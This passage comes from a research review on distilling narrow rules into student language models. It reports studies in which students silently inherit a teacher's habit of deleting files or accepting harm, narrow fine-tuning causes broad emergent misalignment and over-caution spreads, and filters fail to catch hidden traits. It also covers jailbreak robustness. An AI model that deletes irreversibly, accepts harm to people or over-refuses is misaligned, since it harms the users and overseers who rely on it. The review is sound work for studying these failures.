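At the greatest strength, $\tau$ is $(60-6)/(92-4) = 0.61$ for Qwen and 0.32 for Llama. Llama's student hardly changed until its teacher had lost nearly all restraint, whereas Qwen's followed its teacher throughout. König and colleagues attribute this to a firmer alignment in Llama, but they tested only one model of each kind. They also did not subtract a random direction of the same size as a control, so part of the loss may come from imitating a disturbed model. At the greatest strength, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were degenerate.

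### A habit of deleting

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied a tendency to delete, which matters directly to the file assistant. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right response. They then had this teacher write plans for harmless tasks, such as listing records or generating reports. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained any of 25 kinds of word, such as "delete", "purge" or "clean", and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest.

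On 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of this increase came from the format of the teacher's short, single-action plans, since a student that learns to act immediately will sometimes do so by deleting something. A control student, whose teacher had trained on the same tasks with reversible actions instead of deletions, acted destructively 6.9% of the time. When the agents could look at a file before acting and the environment carried out their commands, 33.9% of the student's sessions ended with something destroyed, compared with 11.2% for that control and 6.4% for the original model.

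Results on the ambiguous tasks ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs. Transfer to a different model family was weaker. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher averaged 25.5% over three runs, against a starting rate of 16.2%, but one run ended at 3.6%.

Dang and colleagues also included 20 tasks in which the prompt forbids destruction, including one about an account under an active legal hold. The students acted destructively on 0–3% of these tasks in every configuration but one, where the rate was 14.1%. They also kept most of their ability, scoring 65.7% on MMLU against 68.4% for the original model. A student could therefore pass checks on held files and general ability even if it had become much more likely to delete anything else.

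Dang and colleagues trained another teacher to act destructively only when a trigger phrase appeared, and its students inherited none of this behaviour. But the teacher had learned the condition poorly, and in other work students trained on a teacher's probabilities have learned refusals that depend on a trigger.

### Imprinting

Subliminal learning from number lists mostly requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Distilling a rule from a larger model, however, often means training a student from a different model family on ordinary text. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites evidence that natural language can carry a trait between different architectures, and reports that once a trait reaches one student, it fades only slowly along a chain of further students. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested transfer between model families using ordinary, correct answers.

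The researchers began with Qwen3-32B and wrote 22 first-person scenarios that stop at a decision. In one, a change carries a two percent chance of injury. The harm-avoiding version of the model learned to delay the change until it had removed the risk, and the harm-accepting version learned to treat two percent as low enough to proceed. During training, the researchers pushed each model's activations towards the opposite ending so that it had to learn the intended one firmly.

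They measured the result on ManagerBench, in which a model runs an operation and must choose between its goal and people's safety. In one scenario, faster delivery routes would halve delivery times but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Harm avoidance is the share of these scenarios in which the model protects people. Control pragmatism is the share of similar scenarios, with only property at stake, in which it pursues the goal. Harm avoidance was 50.6% for the original model, 24.9% for the harm-accepting version and 56.3% for the harm-avoiding version. Neither version's scores for knowledge, instruction following or refusing harmful requests differed significantly from the original's.

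The original model and both versions then answered 16,364 science and maths questions, step by step. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version, including a neutral control, answered correctly at least once, and used one correct answer from each teacher. The resulting training sets cover the same questions and contain no harmful requests or refusals. They trained three smaller models from different developers on each set, using adapters of rank 64:

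| Student | Measure | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | New science questions | 36.5% | 57.9% | 54.8% | 56.0% |
| | Harm avoidance | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| | Control pragmatism | 93.5% | 95.3% | 89.4% | 85.4% |
| Ministral-8B | New science questions | 38.6% | 44.5% | 46.9% | 44.5% |
| | Harm avoidance | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% |
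| | Control pragmatism | 97.8% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 92.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | New science questions | 60.2% | 64.1% | 62.3% | 64.2% |
| | Harm avoidance | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |
| | Control pragmatism | 94.7% | 92.7% | 86.2% | 81.7% |

Science scores rose whichever teacher wrote the answers, although Granite's gains were too small to be significant. The teacher made a large difference to harm avoidance, with a gap of 27.7 points for the Qwen student and 23.5 for Granite. When Tang and Yen repeated the training twice with different random seeds, the gap stayed in the same direction, at 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite.

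The cautious students learned a different balance between caution and getting things done, rather than a narrow rule against harming people. They became less willing to take practical actions even when only property was at risk. Granite held back in 18% of these scenarios after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher, up from 5%. Some of this over-caution was already in the teacher, whose control pragmatism (the share of these scenarios in which it took the practical action) had dropped from 92.3% to 87.0%. Some came with distillation from Qwen3-32B in general, since training on the original teacher's answers alone lowered Granite's control pragmatism to 86.2%.

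The students' refusals of harmful requests followed no consistent pattern. Training on any of the three teachers raised the Qwen student's compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench from 12.5% to between 20.5% and 22%, but somewhat lowered Granite's. The teachers differed little in their own refusals, so there was little difference for the students to learn.

The effect also depended on the teacher's family. When Tang and Yen repeated the whole procedure with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as the teacher, the gap was 13.6 points for the Qwen student, 6.0 for Ministral and almost nothing for Granite.

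### Which words carried the disposition

Tang and Yen looked for the signal at divergence tokens, positions where the two altered teachers, given the same preceding text, would write different next words. About 2% of positions qualified. Most of these held ordinary words, such as "how" and "rather" in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and "hold" and "outcome" in the other teacher's. Leaving these positions out of the loss cut the gap by 29% for the Qwen student and 59% for Granite, without a significant change in science scores. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not reduce the gap.

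Much of the signal is therefore elsewhere, or spread too thinly for this method to find. Paraphrasing all the answers with another model did not remove the gap either. After Qwen2.5-7B paraphrased them, about two-thirds of the words from divergence positions were still points of divergence.

The disposition passed to the students even when they wrote all the training text themselves. In on-policy distillation with reverse KL, students of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm more often than students of the harm-accepting teacher, by 7.4 points for Qwen and 9.1 for Granite. The gap is smaller than with the teachers' text, which is expected if reverse KL mostly strengthens choices the student already makes. However, the comparison is confounded because the on-policy runs also used a different learning rate and shorter training.

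Correcting the students afterwards helped only partly. Tang and Yen applied direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, using 5,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. Harm avoidance rose in all the students they treated, but it remained lower in students of the harm-accepting teacher than in those of the original teacher, at 39.3% against 52.1% for Qwen and 65.5% against 72.5% for Granite. The correction also reduced control pragmatism in the Granite student of the original teacher from 86.2% to 68.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 safety answers instead cut harm avoidance to below 8% in every student and raised compliance with harmful requests to at least 60%.

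Changing the source of the data worked better. When the original teacher wrote half of the answers and the harm-accepting teacher wrote the rest, the Qwen student's harm avoidance was statistically indistinguishable from that of a student trained only on the original teacher's answers. The Granite student needed three-quarters of the answers to come from the original teacher for the same result.

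### Narrow training that changes everything

In imprinting, the student picks up a broad disposition from data about something else. Conversely, training on one narrow behaviour can change a model's behaviour everywhere. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it then endorsed AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny in unrelated conversations. They called this emergent misalignment. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, report that others have since found it across model families and after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial and risk-taking advice. They also cite evidence from models' internals that harmful fine-tuning makes a model generally misaligned more easily than it makes the model behave badly on only one subject.

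A simple case shows why a general change might be easier to learn than a narrow one. Suppose training can produce the new behaviour by adding a vector $v$ to the model's activations on every input. A narrow version would add $s(x)\,v$, where $s(x)$ is 1 inside the intended subject and 0 outside it. If every training example lies inside the subject, the two versions have the same loss, but the narrow one must also learn to compute $s$. If a share $q$ of the examples lie outside the subject, and the unwanted change adds $c$ nats of loss on each of them, the narrow version's average loss is lower by $qc$ nats per example.

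Caution can spread this way, as harmful behaviour can. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model only on refusals of political propaganda, it began to refuse safe requests on other subjects.

Askin and colleagues measured how far a narrow change spreads by fine-tuning models to give harmful answers in three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four kinds of task (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained a separate model on each of the twelve combinations and tested it on all of them. Harmful behaviour spread easily between subjects but less easily between kinds of task. A model trained on harmful medical tutoring also tutored harmfully on finance, but its critiques were less affected. If constraints spread similarly, a student that learns to keep held invoices during clean-ups might extend the rule to held recordings more readily than to a different job, such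 as moving files between drives.

In a small model trained from scratch on artificial tasks, changes also spread more widely from tasks the model had learned well. The researchers suggest that a well-learned task uses the same computation across subjects, so changing it in one subject changes it in all of them. This fits results from the toy networks of Bruijns and colleagues, in which refusal training on one task affected another less when the two tasks used separate parts of the network.

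### Comparing three kinds of distillation

Askin and colleagues then used the misaligned models as teachers. Each student began as the original model and learned from its teacher on harmless prompts, through sampled text, the teacher's full probabilities or on-policy scoring. Another model screened the teachers' answers and removed any that were still harmful. The table gives the average share of misaligned but coherent answers from Llama-3.1-8B students. The original model scored 6.7% and the teachers 83.3%:

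| How the student learned | Varied everyday prompts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Teacher's probabilities on its own text | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Student's text, scored by the teacher | 67.2% | 24.5% |

On everyday prompts, on-policy distillation, in which the student never saw any text the teacher had written, passed on more misalignment than training on the teacher's text did. Filtering harmful answers out of the student's own text did not prevent this. On-policy distillation mostly failed to pass on Spanish reasoning in the experiment by Piskorz and colleagues, but a shift in judgement, unlike a switch of language, can show in many small choices the student already makes. The shared base model may also explain why the on-policy effect was larger here than in imprinting.

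Students picked up far less misalignment from maths problems than from everyday prompts, even though they saw more than six times as many maths problems. What passed depended on the teacher that scored the text, more than on the model that wrote it. Askin and colleagues had a Qwen3-14B teacher, misaligned on medical tutoring, score text from another model that was misaligned on summarising sport. The student gave misaligned answers 51.7% of the time, almost the same as when the first teacher scored its own text (52.8%), and on the same kinds of task. With the roles reversed, the student gave misaligned answers only 12.8% of the time, close to the 16.4% it reached when the sport summariser scored its own text.

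Developers can use prompts to limit how much a student absorbs, but innocuous prompts cannot make a bad teacher safe. Students that matched their teachers' probabilities on textbook solutions to maths problems, which no teacher had written, still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time.

### Keeping the rest out

A developer who wants to pass on only the constraint should therefore choose a teacher that otherwise differs from the student as little as possible. The closest match is a copy of the student prompted to follow the constraint. Hidden traits transfer most easily between models that share a base model, but this copy differs from the student only through the effects of its prompt, so it can pass on nothing else. Those effects may include general caution.

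If only a larger model can apply the rule, choosing a teacher from a different family than the student's offers limited protection against passing on unwanted traits. It would probably stop traits from passing through number lists, but the students in *Imprinting* came from different model families than their teachers and still absorbed their dispositions from worked science answers. No base model seems safe in general, either. Ministral-8B showed almost no subliminal learning from numbers, yet its harm avoidance differed by 15 points depending on which Qwen3-32B teacher had written the answers it was trained on.

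Screening the text for the unwanted trait is weak protection too. When Dang and colleagues used a second language model to check for any hint of deletion, it removed one of 1,200 plans, and the students' average rate of destructive choices did not fall. Training the student on less of the teacher's output is more promising. Tian and colleagues trained on four replies per conversation, which gives the student fewer chances to pick up unrelated habits, though they did not test for dispositions of this kind. The original student can also supply the answers to ordinary requests, much as the original Qwen3-32B did when Tang and Yen mixed their sources.

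A developer could also leave divergence tokens out of the loss, but only on requests that the rule does not cover. On a held file, the positions where a teacher with the rule differs from one without it are what the student needs to learn. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) instead identifies a direction associated with an unwanted trait and removes it from the weight updates, which reduced the trait in the students while preserving their performance on the task. For a constraint, the difficulty would be removing a general reluctance to act without also removing the rule.

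Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, prevented subliminal learning from number lists, but Tang and Yen, Dang and colleagues, and Askin and colleagues all trained their language-model students with adapters. It is unknown whether full fine-tuning would also stop a student from picking up a disposition from ordinary answers, and an adapter may disturb the student less in other ways.

None of these precautions has been tested on a teacher whose only peculiarity is a narrow rule, so a developer has to check the student directly. The developer can train a control student on the same requests, answered by the same teacher without the rule. Differences between the control and the student before training come from the teacher, and differences between the control and the constrained student come from the rule. For the file assistant, the tests should include old files with no hold marking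 and no clear instruction, where the right choice is to archive the file or ask. A student that has become too ready or too reluctant to delete could mishandle these files and still handle every held file correctly.

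## Constraints that depend on what the student knows

A student can learn the wrong rule even from a teacher with no unwanted habits. The rule "do not state what you do not know" applies to different questions for different models, because they know different things. A smaller student that copies its teacher's replies will therefore answer some questions it should decline, and may decline some it could answer.

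### How copying can teach a model to guess

The researcher Leo Gao made this argument in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behaviour cloning is training a model to reproduce demonstrations, and sampled-text distillation is one form of it. Gao had human demonstrators in mind. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar case in a 2023 talk. He predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's text would learn to make things up more often, as The Decoder reported. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, spelled out the reasoning, which has four premises:

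1. The developer trains the student on questions paired with the teacher's answers, without knowing which of those facts the student already has.
2. If the student has the fact, the example strengthens a good habit, which is reporting what it has stored.
3. If the student lacks the fact, it can lower its loss by memorising this one answer or by learning to give a plausible answer anyway. Memorising helps with one question, while guessing carries over to every similar question.
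4. If the teacher replies "I don't know" to a question the student could answer, the example trains the student to withhold what it knows.

Schulman illustrates the third premise with a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off from Star Wars. If the film is missing from a model's original training data, training the model on the correct answer, "Solo", teaches it to name a film it has never read about.

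Gao's version can be written as a formula. Let $h$ be something the teacher knows and the student does not. The student that best fits the teacher's answers is

$$p_S(y \mid x) = \sum_h p(h \mid x)\, p_T(y \mid x, h)$$

where $p(h \mid x)$ is how likely the student considers each possibility. This student behaves as if it picked a value of $h$ at random from its own beliefs and then answered as confidently as if it had looked it up. Suppose the question is the year of a treaty, and the student gives 1912 a probability of 0.4, 1913 0.3, 1914 0.2 and 1915 0.1. The teacher always states the year, so the best-fitting student always states one too, and even its likeliest answer is wrong 60% of the time. If it instead replied "I don't know" half the time, its loss on each such question would rise by $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The training therefore penalises it for admitting ignorance.

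Gao points out that the same thing happens with skills. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than its demonstrator will use a calculator too rarely, because it copies how often the demonstrator needed one. Conversely, a model that knows more than its demonstrator gathers information it does not need. Goldberg adds that in distillation, a student learns to abstain on questions that it could answer but its teacher could not.

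Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. The first was that fine-tuning can add facts when it changes more than a model's last layers, so the student may learn the answer. Raghavendra and colleagues did add recent news events to a model this way, but this helps only with facts in the training set, and Goldberg's concern is about questions outside it. The second objection was that InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, made things up less often after training on demonstrations than before. However, OpenAI measured this on tasks such as summarising, where the model can check its answer against the text it is given, so the result is only weak evidence about questions that a model must answer from memory.

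### Ten questions

Suppose the teacher knows the answers to questions 1 to 8 and correctly replies "I don't know" to 9 and 10. The student knows five answers, to questions 1 to 4 and 9. Assume that training makes the student copy the teacher's choice to answer or abstain but gives it no new facts. The results depend on which replies the developer uses:

| Training data | Known answers given | Guesses | Known answers withheld | Correct abstentions |
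|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the teacher's replies | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the replies that give an answer | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the replies "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Replies chosen by what the student knows | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The teacher never breaks the rule, and the student in the first row copies its choices perfectly. But the student breaks the rule on four of the five questions it cannot answer and needlessly refuses one of the five it can. A developer who checked only how closely the student matched the teacher would miss these errors.

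The number of errors depends on how much the two models' knowledge overlaps. Suppose the teacher knows the answers to eight of ten questions and the student knows five. If they share $k$ answers, a student that copies all the teacher's replies guesses $8-k$ times and withholds $5-k$ answers it knows, making $13-2k$ errors. Since $k$ must be between 3 and 5, the student makes between three and seven errors. Even if the teacher knows everything the student does, the student still guesses three times. If the less-informed model is the teacher and they share four answers, the student withholds four answers and guesses once.

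### Evidence on guessing

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, gave the argument early support. They found that a model's made-up answers tend to resemble the responses paired with questions beyond its knowledge in its fine-tuning data. Developers could therefore change what a model does when it doesn't know the answer by changing the responses in those examples.

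More recent work shows students copying the form of an answer without learning its facts. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, one student had to recall several numbers in sequence. After on-policy training with reverse KL, it followed the teacher's step-by-step format without a mistake but filled in wrong numbers, such as 0135 for 8135. With forward KL, the student learned the numbers too, so premise 3 depends partly on the loss.

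Distillation may be worst at passing on facts that the teacher predicts with low confidence. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) sorts facts into five groups by the entropy of the teacher's predictions. In the higher-entropy groups, the teacher gave the correct token less probability, distillation trained the student less strongly towards it, and the student recalled fewer facts. A student is therefore likely to finish training unable to recall some facts that its teacher can.

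A teacher can also be overconfident. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examines questions that students answered correctly before distillation and wrongly afterwards. On factual questions, the most common failure was an invented answer, which the paper traces to overconfidence the teacher acquired in reinforcement learning. Both teacher and student broke the rule here, so better teachers might prevent some of these failures.

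In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026), showing the student several of the teacher's answers to each question reduced invented answers. If the teacher gives two different years for a treaty, the student learns that the year is uncertain. But the student learns only the teacher's uncertainty, so it will treat a fact as certain if the teacher does, even if the student has never seen that fact before.

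### Questions about events after training

News that appeared after a model's training data ended gives a simple test, since the model can only guess. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, asked models about news from August to December 2025, after all the models' training data ended, and about news from 2023, which the training data covered. Each prompt gave the date and asked for only the exact answer.

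Four models that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1 refused only 8.15% of the late-2025 questions on average. Five instruction-tuned models, trained to follow instructions but not distilled from R1, refused 24.52%. Four of those five match the distilled models in family and size, which allows a closer comparison. The third row shows three models that other developers had fine-tuned on reasoning traces:

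| Models | Refused, late-2025 questions | Refused, 2023 questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned (four matched models) | 26.7% | 11.5% | 15.2 points |
| Distilled from R1 | 8.15% | 5.0% | 3.1 points |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning traces | 77.4% | 73.6% | 3.8 points |

A model that follows the rule should refuse the late-2025 questions far more often. The instruction-tuned models did so to some extent, but the distilled models answered nearly everything, and the third group refused nearly everything. The distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model refused about one in 230 late-2025 questions.

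The distilled models answered more often than the matched models but were not right more often. They were right on 14.6% of the late-2025 questions, against 14.8% for the matched models, counting both exact answers and longer replies that contained the right answer. They were wrong on about 77%, compared with 58% for the matched models.

The result fits the argument, but its cause is uncertain. DeepSeek was teaching these students to reason, so their training data probably contained few abstentions. DeepSeek also did not always start from the instruction-tuned models, so some students may never have had the restraint they appear to have lost. The third group shows that training on reasoning traces can increase refusals as well as reduce them.

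### Taking the labels from the student

Abstention training usually avoids a mismatch between the constraint and the student's knowledge by testing the student first. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) counts a question as known if the student answers it correctly before training, and as unknown otherwise. It then scores the trained student on whether it still answers the known questions correctly and abstains on the unknown ones. The developer needs correct answers to sort and score the questions, and a larger model can often supply them. The larger model then grades the student's answers instead of writing replies for the student to copy.

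A single test answer is a noisy label of whether the student knows something. If the student guesses right one time in four, a quarter of its guesses will count as knowledge. Requiring four correct answers out of four cuts that to 0.4%, but a question that the student gets right 90% of the time will then pass only 66% of the time. The remaining third of such questions would train it to withhold answers it usually gets right. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) identifies the same two risks, over-abstaining and making things up, and bases its labels on the model's internal beliefs instead.

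Reinforcement learning can put the boundary in the right place without separate labels. Goldberg suggests a high score for a correct answer, a low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. With scores of 1, 0 and −2, a model that is right with probability $p$ does better by answering only if

$$p - 2(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, if } p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Here $p$ is the student's own chance of being right, so the teacher's knowledge does not affect the boundary. Goldberg notes that this training cannot reward "I don't know" if the model never says it, and proposes first teaching it the phrase from examples. Schulman similarly suggests that a model can learn how to express uncertainty from demonstrations, and then learn when to do so from reinforcement.

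Using a frozen copy of the student as the teacher, with an instruction such as "say so if you are not sure", should also avoid the mismatch, because the copy has the same knowledge as the student. This works only if the copy can tell when it is guessing, which Schulman thinks language models can do, at least for simple questions.

### Conditions in the input and conditions in the student

The mismatch disappears when the condition is visible in the input. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision*, distilled abstention from larger models using SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages. About half of its test questions have no answer in the passage, and the model should then abstain. The teacher and the student see the same passage, so the correct reply is the same for both. These are the results of on-policy distillation with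 forward KL:

| Student and teacher | Measure | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, taught by Qwen3-4B | Correct abstentions | 55.7% | 69.9% | 62.3% |
| | Exact matches, all questions | 60.1% | 71.4% | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, taught by Llama-3.1-8B | Correct abstentions | 46.2% | 68.2% | 69.5% |
| | Exact matches, all questions | 54.2% | 65.7% | 67.1% |

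If a correct abstention counts as an exact match, as is usual on this test, the extra abstentions account for about 7 of the Qwen student's 11 points of improvement and 11 of the Llama student's 11.5. So neither student got worse on the questions that do have answers. The Qwen student overtook its teacher, perhaps because Hou and colleagues trained it only on questions the teacher answered correctly at least once in eight attempts. A method in which several teachers debate was less narrow. It raised the Llama student's correct abstentions to 64.4% but lowered its exact matches to 48.8%, so the student must have lost many answers it used to get right.

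A rule whose condition is visible in the input can also be the wrong rule. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests models that answer questions using retrieved documents, and accepts answers from either the documents or the model's own knowledge. Two Qwen models had learned from the Trust-Align method to abstain whenever the documents did not state the answer. The 3-billion-parameter model abstained correctly on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy on those fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The rule it had learned depended only on the documents, while the test also required it to consider what it knew.

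Different kinds of abstention may be hard to separate inside a model. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes abstaining because a question is ambiguous, because the model lacks the knowledge, and because the request is harmful. It describes earlier work in which several kinds of refusal had distinct directions in a model's activations, but steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. A student that learns to admit ignorance may therefore also become more likely to refuse for other reasons.

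A developer can sort constraints by where the condition lies:

| Constraint | Where the condition lies | Who can supply the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keep files marked "hold: active" | In the file listing | The teacher |
| Abstain if the passage lacks the answer | In the passage | The teacher |
| Abstain on events after training ended | Partly in the date, partly in the student | The teacher, if it is given the student's cut-off date |
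| Do not state what you do not know | In the student | The student's own results |
| Ask a lawyer if unsure whether a file is evidence | Partly in the file, partly in the student | The student's own results, graded by a better judge |

The developer of the file assistant could easily get the last rule wrong. A large teacher may be able to tell from a contract whether a court would want it, so it may rarely ask. A small student that copies the teacher will ask just as rarely and guess in the difficult cases. The developer should instead have the student judge a set of files, have the teacher or a lawyer mark its judgements, and train it to ask about the kinds of file it gets wrong. These labels go out of date whenever the student's abilities change, so the developer should collect them after any other distillation has finished.

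## Whether the constraint lasts and reaches new situations

A student that correctly keeps held files and deletes the others when its training ends may not continue to do so. Staff will phrase requests in ways the training data never covered, the developer will edit the system prompt, and someone will probably fine-tune the model again to improve something else. A student can keep following the rule after one of these changes and break it after another, so each change needs its own test. Most of the evidence comes from models that refuse harmful requests, because few researchers have tracked whether models keep following a narrower rule over time.

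### Copying reasons instead of refusals

Refusal training pairs each harmful request with a short refusal. A student can fit these pairs by reacting to a surface feature the requests share, such as a dangerous word, and may then answer a harmful request worded to hide its purpose. Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, tries to teach the student how to decide whether to refuse, as well as the refusal itself. A developer gives a teacher each request and the written policy that applies to it, and the teacher writes out its reasoning before it answers. The developer discards any harmful answers, removes the policy, and trains the student on the request, the reasoning and the answer. For the held invoice, the student would learn to write that the listing shows an active hold, so it must keep the file.

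Shi, Wang and colleagues, in *EASE*, compared the two approaches on three small models, using the same harmful requests for both. They then tested the students on WildJailbreak, a set of 2,000 harmful requests that use tricks to hide their purpose. Their own method, EASE, adds a second stage to deliberative alignment. The table also gives the average length of the students' answers to HellaSwag, a commonsense test, and their accuracy on school maths problems:

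| Student | Measure | Before training | Bare refusals | Deliberative alignment | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Disguised harmful requests answered | 42.8% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 6.9% |
| | Tokens per commonsense answer | 29 | 30 | 317 | 31 |
| | School maths | 63.8% | 63.0% | 62.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Disguised harmful requests answered | 46.7% | 18.5% | 11.2% | 5.4% |
| | Tokens per commonsense answer | 37 | 27 | 331 | 35 |
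| | School maths | 76.0% | 74.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Disguised harmful requests answered | 32.5% | 12.7% | 11.1% | 3.4% |
| | Tokens per commonsense answer | 27 | 29 | 340 | 33 |
| | School maths | 70.2% | 66.2% | 69.9% | 69.8% |

Qwen students trained to copy the reasoning failed roughly half as often as those trained on bare refusals, though copying it made little difference to Llama on this test. It also made every answer about 300 tokens longer, because the students reasoned about safety even when the question was harmless. An assistant on a staff laptop processing forty invoices this way would write about 12,000 extra tokens.

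The second stage of EASE removes most of that overhead. Shi and colleagues found disguised requests that the original student answered, and trained the student to reason about 1,500 of them. The training data also included 1,750 ordinary requests and 1,000 openly harmful ones, all with direct replies. Afterwards the three students reasoned on about 80% of the disguised requests, on at most 4.5% of the openly harmful requests in another test, and never on the general ability tests. The students had learned a second conditional behaviour, when to reason, from examples of requests that call for reasoning and requests that don't.

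The gain in safety over deliberative alignment is less certain. In the 1.5-billion-parameter student, the second stage left failures almost unchanged (6.5% without it and 6.9% with it), so the advantage probably comes from the teacher, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Shi and colleagues chose that teacher after trying several on 250 prompts from the same WildJailbreak test, which favours it on that test. On a separate collection of jailbreak prompts, the 1.5-billion-parameter student did slightly worse with EASE than with deliberative alignment (3.5% against 2.2%), while the other two students did slightly better with EASE. None of the tests measured refusals of harmless requests that look harmful.

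### Failures that come from the original student

Students that copy good reasoning still give some unsafe answers. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, looked for the source of these answers in 42 pairings of seven teachers with six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. When they sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had drawn one unsafe answer drew mostly safe ones. The students could apply the rule to these requests but did so inconsistently.

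They then compared each student with the same model before training, computing the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities and averaging it over each answer. The divergence was lower for unsafe answers than for safe ones, so when a student failed, it was behaving much as it had before training. The same pattern was clearer in the models' internal states at the end of an answer. Training had evidently added a new way of responding without removing the old one.

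In Pathmanathan and Huang's filter, the student writes eight answers, and a program keeps the one whose final internal state least resembles the original model's. Averaged over the 42 pairings, this cut the rate of unsafe answers by a relative 28% to 35% on three tests, while picking one of the eight at random changed almost nothing. Picking the answer the student was most confident in raised the rate by 46% to 87%, apparently because the student was more confident in its old behaviour.

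The filter reduced accuracy by a relative 7.6% on school maths and 11.4% on MMLU. It could also favour refusals in general, since a refusal may differ from the original model's style simply because it is a refusal. Pathmanathan and Huang did not test for that. Producing one reply also takes eight answers and a copy of the original model. The diagnosis may be more useful than the filter, because if a student still sometimes deletes a held file, its developer can check whether those sessions resemble the original model's and add training examples of that kind.

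The two studies disagree about how a teacher's size affects its students. Shi and colleagues found that moderately sized reasoning models taught their 1.5-billion-parameter student better than the full DeepSeek-R1 did, and that a 7-billion-parameter teacher was too weak. Pathmanathan and Huang found no consistent relation between a teacher's size and its students' safety, but they did find that weak teachers reduced their students' ability. Qwen2.5-14B lost about half of its score on general tests after learning from the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

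Reasoning can also be worse than a plain refusal if a weak model writes it. Lee and colleagues, who train a model on its own refusals, asked Qwen3-0.6B to evaluate a request's risks and give a reasoned refusal. The resulting students gave more harmful answers than students trained with a plain instruction to refuse. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning weakened the constraint. For the hold rule, a single line quoting the file's status before each decision might be enough, since the small model only has to read a label.

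### When the prompt comes back

A cautious company might train the hold rule into the model's weights and leave it in the system prompt as well. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, tested whether this is harmless. They used the context distillation of Ye and colleagues, which gives a prompt $c$ only to the teacher:

$$L = \text{KL}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

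When the student was tested again with the prompt restored, it did worse than without the prompt in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task, even though it had learned from a teacher that used that prompt. Before distillation, for example, Llama-3.2-3B scored 60.0% on medical questions without the prompt and 73.2% with it. After distillation, it scored 74.8% without the prompt and 65.3% with it, and the prompt turned 15.7% of its correct answers into wrong ones.

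This can happen because the loss includes only the student's behaviour without the prompt, $p_S(\cdot \mid x)$. Its behaviour with the prompt, $p_S(\cdot \mid x, c)$, can drift as the weights change. For example, the effects of the prompt and the training might add up. Suppose prompting a model with the hold rule raises its chance of wrongly keeping a look-alike from 1% to 5%, and training builds the same shift into the weights. If the prompt then shifts the log-odds by the same amount again, the student wrongly keeps 22% of look-alikes. Its accuracy on held files would only improve, so a test on those alone would miss the damage.

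Most of the drops were smaller than Llama's. On five of the eight medical and safety-classification settings, accuracy changed by about 2 points or less, which is within the noise for 500 questions. In two others the prompt still helped. Wang and colleagues ran each combination once. In the text games they also played each position only once with random sampling, so some wins would have become losses on a rerun with the same prompt. All the prompts were meant to improve a skill rather than prohibit a behaviour.

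Their remedy adds a second term that ties the student's answers with the prompt to its answers without it:

$$L' = L + \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\bar p_S(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

The added term treats the answers without the prompt as fixed during training, so only the answers with the prompt change. In 12 of the 14 settings, it reduced the share of correct answers that the prompt overturned. For Llama-3.2-3B on medical questions, the share fell from 15.7% to 1.6%. But the student also stops benefiting from a prompt it still needs. In one game, a student won 86.5% of positions with the prompt before the term was added and only 70.1% after.

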